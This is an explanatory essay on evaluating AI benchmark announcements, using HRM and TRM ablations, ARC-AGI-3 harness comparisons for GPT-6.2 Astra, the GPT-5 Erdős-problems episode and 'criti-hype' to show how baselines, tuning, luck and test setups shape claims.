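The largest drop comes from changing how the software traces an error back through the calculations that produced it, which it must do to correct the weights. HRM saves memory by tracing the error only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues defended this shortcut partly by arguing that a brain could plausibly do something similar. TRM traces the error through a full cycle of updates, and going back to HRM's shortcut removes almost all of TRM's advantage over HRM.

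As with Larch 2, the separate drops don't sum to the total gain. The seven drops add up to 79 points, but TRM beat HRM by only 32.4.

### Voting, identifiers and guesses

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, took a trained TRM and changed only how they ran it. The model solved 40.00% of the tasks with a vote among its answers to 1,000 variants of each puzzle, and 29.25% with a single attempt at the original puzzle. Voting accounted for 10.75 points, more than a quarter of the score. ARC Prize had found that HRM lost little when it voted over fewer variants, so the value of voting seems to depend on the model or on the number of votes.

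When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the puzzle identifiers with blank or random ones, TRM solved none of the puzzles. They also found that its accuracy was 38.25% after the first of its four cycles of updates and 40.50% after the last. This agrees with ARC Prize's finding that repeated refinement helps more during training than at test time. However, Roye-Azar and colleagues tested only one trained copy of TRM. Getting 29% of these puzzles right in a single pass is still remarkable for a model with so few weights.

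Even the word "refinement" may not describe what HRM does. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's answers to individual Sudoku puzzles from round to round. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly, as if the model were improving its answer step by step. But on a single puzzle, the error typically stayed level for many rounds and then suddenly dropped to zero, or never reached zero. HRM also failed on some puzzles with only one empty cell.

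Ren and Liu concluded that the loop works more like a series of guesses. They also trained HRM on easier puzzles and gave it more chances to guess by using rearranged copies of each puzzle and several saved versions of the model. These changes raised accuracy from 54.5% to 96.9%. The improvement supports the guessing explanation but doesn't prove it, since voting over many attempts can also help a model that reasons imperfectly. The loop contributes to the score under either explanation.

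### Does the hierarchy matter at all?

*Universal Reasoning Model* (December 2025), which introduces a later model of this family, attributes HRM's gains to recurrence (running the same network repeatedly on its own internal state) probably more than to explicit hierarchy. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this, with one exception.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that recurrent models clearly beat single-pass models on Sudoku. A recurrent transformer with a single internal state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. Rodrigues and Kang also interfered with HRM's two states to see what each did. The slow state held the developing solution in Sudoku, but in mazes the fast state carried most of the route until the final step. The labels "planner" and "worker" therefore don't describe a fixed division of labour.

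*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of weights and otherwise identical training. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules change a grid of cells. Separate modules had done worse on Sudoku in TRM's table, but that version also had twice as many weights.

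Details unlikely to make headlines made a larger difference. In one test on the Game of Life, the software calculated each correction from 8,192 examples. The model got 63% of unfamiliar cases right when the software processed those examples all at once, compared with 38% when it processed them in four portions. Shakhvalieva and colleagues combined the best settings in a model with 13.6 million weights that reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Because this model differs from HRM in many ways, its score doesn't show how much any one setting contributed.

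The exception concerns fast and slow updates. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM only one internal state, its Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, got a single state to work well. Some of the numbers in their model's state change quickly, others change slowly, and the model reads its answer only from the slow ones. With the same number of weights and amount of compute as TRM, it averaged 92.1% at its best point in training, compared with 88.3% for TRM.

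Glass and colleagues then removed these features separately. By the end of training, the complete model scored 91.2%. The score was 81.9% when all the numbers changed at one moderate speed and 55.0% when they all changed as fast as possible. So Wang and colleagues may have been right that a mixture of fast and slow processing helps, at least on Sudoku, even though two separate modules are unnecessary. Glass and colleagues did not repeat this ablation on ARC tasks, where ARC Prize had found little benefit from the hierarchy.

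### Weak baselines, unequal tuning and luck

A comparison can credit the right component but misjudge the size of the gain, for example because the baseline is faulty. A maze often has several equally short routes, but the maze test accepts only the one the original search program would choose. TRM's software made extra training examples by flipping and rotating both the maze and its solution. The resulting routes were still as short as possible, but often weren't the ones the search program would have chosen, so the training examples contradicted the test.

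Glass and colleagues corrected those examples, and TRM reached 94.5% in their tests, compared with the published 85.3%. Their own new model reached 94.2%. Had they used the published figure as their baseline, they could have announced an improvement of 9 points where there was none. (They had also adjusted other parts of TRM's training, so the corrected examples may not explain the whole rise.)

Unequal tuning has a similar effect. Every model has settings that engineers choose by trial and error, such as how far to adjust the weights after each batch of examples. Researchers naturally spend more time tuning their own invention than its rival. To make the comparison fairer, Glass and colleagues searched thoroughly for good TRM settings and got a slightly better Sudoku result than the one TRM's inventor had published.

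Luck enters in two ways. The first is the choice of test questions. If a model has a probability p of solving each of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

HRM's 32% on 100 hidden tasks has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the plausible range is roughly 23% to 41%. The fall from 41% on the public tasks may have been partly chance, and ARC Prize notes that nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. The 2% on ARC-AGI-2 is only two or three tasks out of 120.

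Training is also partly random, because a model starts with random weights and sees its examples in a random order. Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice on Sudoku with identical settings but different random starting points. One run scored 70.0% and the other 84.6%. They tested both on more than 420,000 puzzles, so the choice of puzzles can't explain the gap. If the worse run had been the baseline and the better run had included a new component that didn't help, the component would have appeared to add almost 15 points.

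When researchers measure a model can matter just as much. TRM's accuracy fell late in training, so the new model led it by 3.8 points when Glass and colleagues compared the best versions and by 13.9 when they compared the final ones. They reported both figures and warned that the comparison of best versions is slightly biased because they used part of the test set to choose them.

### The same problem in another field

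Researchers have found a similar pattern with optimizers, the rules for updating a model's weights during training. For years, most developers have used one called AdamW, and many papers have announced faster replacements.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers for pre-training language models. Once the researchers tuned each one fairly, most of the claimed advantages over AdamW disappeared. Some earlier comparisons had also stopped too soon, since the ranking often changed as training continued. The best alternatives were still faster than AdamW, but their speedup shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

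A good baseline takes a lot of work. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune before they claim to have beaten AdamW, and recommends giving every optimizer a comparable tuning budget. It also warns that copying AdamW's settings to a new optimizer may make a good optimizer look worse than it is.

The smaller gain can still be worth having. Training that runs 1.1 times as fast needs about 9% less computing, which could save a company roughly $900,000 on a $10 million training run. The comparison only covered models with up to 1.2 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the saving would be as large for today's biggest models.

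## How to judge a new announcement

The researchers who analyzed HRM's components had its code, its weights and plenty of time on fast chips. Someone reading about a new model on release day usually has none of these, but can still learn a lot about it by following the eight steps below.

| Step | Evidence that suffices | What to conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim as a comparison | Two systems, one test and a score for each | There is nothing to check yet |
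| 2. List everything that changed | A description of the model, test setup and settings behind both scores | Credit the release as a whole, not any one part |
| 3. Find what was already available, and when | A dated paper, product or result | It may be new, but nobody has shown that it is |
| 4. Look for the strongest simple baseline | An older or cheaper method that somebody tuned well and ran on the same tasks | The real gain may be smaller than the announced one |
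| 5. Check budgets and hidden test data | Costs for both sides, and tasks the developer could not train on | The score may partly reflect spending or memorised answers |
| 6. Ask who ran the test | An outside tester with published methods | Treat the score as the developer's best case |
| 7. Write down what each explanation predicts | A result that one explanation predicts and the others don't | Keep all the explanations open |
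| 8. Set a date to look again | A date, and a result that would change your mind | Hold the opinion loosely |

Missing evidence limits what a reader can conclude, but it rarely shows that a claim is false.

For example, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and many people disagreed about what the score meant.

### Turning 100% into a comparison

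ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, the organisation that tested HRM. HRM's puzzles were grids with example answers, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The player has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win.

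The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means the player finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. A player can also lose points by taking more actions than the baseline on levels it finishes, so a score of 70% doesn't mean it won 70% of the games.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report on an earlier version of Astra, describes the two test setups that ARC Prize uses. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it wrote between moves. The adapted setup, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it passes the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long (compaction).

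The table shows the best scores in each setup. The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2, come from Faisal (2026), who describes ARC Prize's December announcement in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable's higher score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't name the setup, presumably the adapted one.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference |
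|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

The standard column is the best evidence here about the models themselves because it compares them in the same setup, while each row shows one model in different setups. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra in that column by about 11 points. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a figure of 79% for Fable in November, which put the lead at about 9 points.

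In the adapted column, both the model and the setup change from company to company, so Astra's 2.3-point lead reflects OpenAI's model and software together. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% is even worse, because only one of the two models had its developer's tools.

Even the standard setup may suit some models better than others. OpenAI complained about ARC Prize's setup in July 2026, and The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older method that lacked useful features. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair. A shared interface removes one difference between the models, but it may still put some at a greater disadvantage than others.

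The standard column shows researchers how models compare under identical conditions. The adapted column is more useful to a company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own memory features.

### Why 29.7 points is not the setup's share

Even the 70.3% score required a setup, because a model can't play a game without software that shows it the grid and carries out its moves. No score exists for the model alone, so we can't credit 70.3 of Astra's 100 points to the model and the other 29.7 to the setup.

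The difference also varies with the model's reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels, with the same weights each time.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
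| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The 80.5 points and the 35.9 both describe the same model in the same two setups, but someone who wanted to belittle Astra could quote the first and OpenAI could quote the second.

The ceiling at 100% distorts the difference too. Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra added 7.6 points in the standard setup but no more than a tenth of a point in the adapted one, where there was almost nothing left to gain. A better model will therefore make the setup look less important, even if the setup helps it just as much. (Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, would produce a single number, but only for this pair of models at these settings.)

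The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported the two GPT-6 scores correctly, but the conclusion in its headline is wrong. ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In July, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's standard setup. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Unless ARC Prize changed that setup a great deal, most of the 55-point gain came from the model.

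### What people could already do in July

Both main features of the adapted setup were already in use before November. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026, describes turning on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one game. With OpenAI's setup, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

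Near-perfect scores were not new either. That same month, Zeng and colleagues reported 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, all without changing any weights. Their setup, Schema, has the model write a program that describes how the game works, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building such setups, reported a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, while ARC Prize's own score for that model was 30.16%.

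These are strong baselines for the claim that GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 made it possible to master the games, but they have weaknesses. Schema's developers tested it on public games. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with another model or a higher effort setting and kept the better score.

Keeping the better of two attempts raises the average score even when the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game, so its average on a single attempt is 75. If the tester reruns every 60 and keeps the better result, the average rises to 82.5, because only a quarter of the games will produce two 60s. This rule can't explain a jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier 13% on the public games to 95%, but it does make the 95% somewhat generous.

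By November, a reader could have learned that an elaborate setup brought older models close to 100% on public games. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached a similar score on games that are not public, using general-purpose memory features and no program-writing tools. The 100% in November was only slightly higher. The gain in the standard setup was more informative but got less attention.

It also helps to check who set the human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. It was therefore more efficient than a typical successful beginner, which is impressive in games without instructions, but nobody compared it with people who had practised.

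### Money, hidden games and the tester

Extra computing power explains part of the gain in many AI results, but not in this one. The adapted runs of GPT-6 Astra cost less than the standard ones at every effort level. On games that the model solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one, probably because it didn't have to work out the same things again after every move.

ARC Prize's written testing policy limits evaluations to $10,000 per run, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs in the table cost more. This shows why a reader should compare a tester's rules with its results, though it doesn't cast doubt on the scores.

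The policy also states that each score comes from a single run, so small differences may be luck, such as high effort's 1.3-point lead over maximum effort in the adapted setup. Fable's lead of 9 to 11 points in the standard setup is more likely to be real, though a second run of each model would make that clearer.

ARC Prize scores the big companies' models on "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers while the models play. The companies agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize admits that some could still leak over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. Because the public games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder, it allows the two scores to differ by up to 15 points, so a small leak could go unnoticed.

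A model can benefit from familiarity with a benchmark even when the test questions are hidden. *ARC Prize 2025* discusses a form of overfitting that depends on what a model already knows. A model that has seen many public ARC puzzles may do better on hidden ones because the two sets are similar.

ARC Prize's annual competition is a useful check because its entries run without internet access, so they can't send the games to anyone. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The entry used an open-weight model from Alibaba and a single GPU for nine hours. Its agents tried short sequences of moves and saved the rules they confirmed to files.

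Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, including ways of fitting a large model onto one chip, rather than to any single component. The score isn't directly comparable with Astra's, but it makes leaked answers a less likely explanation for high scores on these games.

It also matters who runs the test. ARC Prize is a non-profit organisation that accepts donations from AI companies. It publishes its donors' names and gives them no access to hidden tasks. Three academics review its methods, though not each result. One of them is Melanie Mitchell, who criticised the misleading names of earlier benchmarks. ARC Prize benefits from attention to its tests, but it has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic.

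In July, OpenAI blamed the standard setup for its model's low score. It had an obvious interest in doing so, but it was right that the setup made a large difference, and ARC Prize later began to report both kinds of score. Rejecting the claim because OpenAI made it would have been a mistake. Still, when only the developer has tested a claim, readers should expect the most flattering conditions and wait for an outsider's result.

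### Three explanations and a date

People have offered or implied at least three explanations for the difference between Astra's two scores. One is that the standard setup holds models back by making them repeat their thinking. If so, other companies' models should also improve with their own adapted setups, and models that think less per move should gain more. The evidence mostly fits. Gemini 4 Argon gained more than Astra, and GPT-6 Astra generally gained more at lower effort settings, although its largest gain came at "low" rather than "none".

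Another possibility is that the high score comes mainly from the adapted setup. If so, weaker models should also get close to 100% with the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction. But these features only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and three times 7.8%, or even 13%, is far below 100%. This suggests that the two features don't explain the high score. Schema's setup could still explain its score, because it gives the model much more help.

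Finally, the model may have learned the hidden games during training. If so, it should do well in both setups, since a memorised solution requires few notes. GPT-6 Astra's 17.5% at low effort in the standard setup is hard to explain if it had simply memorised the games. A partial leak that helped only a little would be harder to rule out.

A reader who accepts the first explanation for now could check it again at the end of June 2027. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027. If ARC Prize still uses both kinds of setup, scores from each should be available by June. If models again score much higher when they keep their reasoning, that will be further evidence for the explanation.

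Low scores on the new benchmark would not discredit the 100% result, because ARC Prize designs each version to be hard for the models available at the time. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026 was 0.51%.

### How quickly a dismissal can go out of date

Sceptics have already been wrong about ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the puzzles that HRM attempted. In May 2025, François Chollet, who created the series, and his colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. That December, ARC Prize reported scores of 37.6% for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for the best system that added a refinement loop to a commercial model. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

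An adapted setup can't explain this rise, because ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-2 without tools or an agent around them. The models thought for longer before answering than earlier ones, but that ability came from their training.

Smaller systems also improved. The winning score in the offline competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public leaderboard.

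In May 2025, leading models could hardly solve these puzzles. It would have been wrong to conclude that this kind of model never could, because a low score describes only the models tested. The lesson doesn't apply to every low score, since some abilities may improve slowly.

The opposite exaggeration is to treat a solved benchmark as proof that AGI has arrived. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and called it the world's most intelligent model. ARC Prize considered the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of real life.

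The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, reached a similar view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepted that the model seemed to be a genuine advance and was pleased that it built explicit models of the games' rules. But he doubted that it would do as well on open-ended tasks, where answers are hard to check.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, keeps a website that lists the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to look for work on problems that the site marked as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

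Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant that Bloom did not know of a published solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post, and rivals mocked OpenAI.

GPT-5 had found papers that the keeper of one website had missed, but Weil's words implied that it had done what no mathematician had managed. Restating his claim as a comparison would have exposed the mistake. Anyone could also have discovered it by checking the papers' dates.

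The finds were still useful, and they let Bloom correct the site. A solution can go unnoticed for decades if it is in a paper mainly about something else, in another language, or in terms that a keyword search would miss. Someone who doesn't know about it may spend months solving the problem again. A model that can recognise the same mathematics under different wording saves that time. OpenAI would have drawn little mockery if it had announced a good search tool for mathematicians.

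The episode did not prove that AI could not do original mathematics either, though many people took it as proof. A failed claim to have solved ten problems is weak evidence about what the next model can do. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open since the 1970s. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes.

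In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people can verify it without trusting Anthropic.

A computer check shows that a proof is correct, but not that it is the first. Establishing priority requires a search of earlier work, which was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the whole field knew it was open. For an obscure Erdős problem, the search may be the hardest part. The check also doesn't show how much credit belongs to Alpöge and how much to Claude.

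Anthropic's launch post also says that its models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that they put a long proof into a form a computer can check. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so a reader who took the formalisation for a new theorem would be repeating Weil's mistake.

### When the explanation is wrong

An announcement usually contains both a result and an explanation, which readers can separate by crossing out the explanation. For example, "HRM solved 32% of the hidden puzzles because of its brain-like hierarchy" becomes "HRM solved 32% of the hidden puzzles", which is true even though the hierarchy contributed little. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra did score 100% in the adapted setup, whatever the reason.

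The test has a different outcome for the Erdős announcement. "GPT-5 solved ten open problems" contains no explanation to cross out, and the result was wrong. Only a different, smaller claim about finding papers remains true.

A wrong explanation can still do harm. Engineers may copy the hierarchy instead of the refinement loop, or a company may buy a new model when it only needed to turn on two settings in its old one. These are good reasons to correct the explanation, but they don't lower the measured score.

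### Criticism that believes the advertising

Some critics accept a company's inflated claims but respond with fear instead of excitement. The historian Lee Vinsel named this "criti-hype" in 2021. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) applies the term to criticism that focuses on harms from models that "work too well", although many AI systems still fail at basic tasks.

Critics who believe claims about a model's performance can overlook the harm its errors cause. Kou and colleagues quote researchers who described facial recognition models as "closely approaching human-level performance". A critic who believes this may warn of cameras that never mistake a face. Rules written only for such cameras would not have protected Robert Williams, whose case Kou and colleagues also cite. He was falsely arrested because a facial recognition system made an error.

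Criti-hype is criticism that repeats an unsupported claim about what a technology can do. It differs from what Intemann calls alarmism, which is any exaggeration of risk, even by a critic who describes the technology's abilities accurately.

The label "criti-hype" is also easy to misuse. A warning isn't criti-hype just because it describes a powerful system, since some systems are powerful. Kou and colleagues cite research from 2022 for the claim that AI often fails at basic tasks, and that claim was better supported then than it is for the leading models of late 2026. Calling every warning criti-hype without checking current abilities is the same kind of mistake as still quoting o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

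Critics' claims therefore need the same eight-step check as companies' claims. Suppose a columnist writes that Astra has reached AGI and will soon replace every office worker. ARC Prize declined to make the first claim, and the second depends on it. Staff at a particular firm would have a much better reason to worry if a report found that Astra had completed the firm's invoices with fewer errors than they did, and somebody outside OpenAI had checked the invoices.
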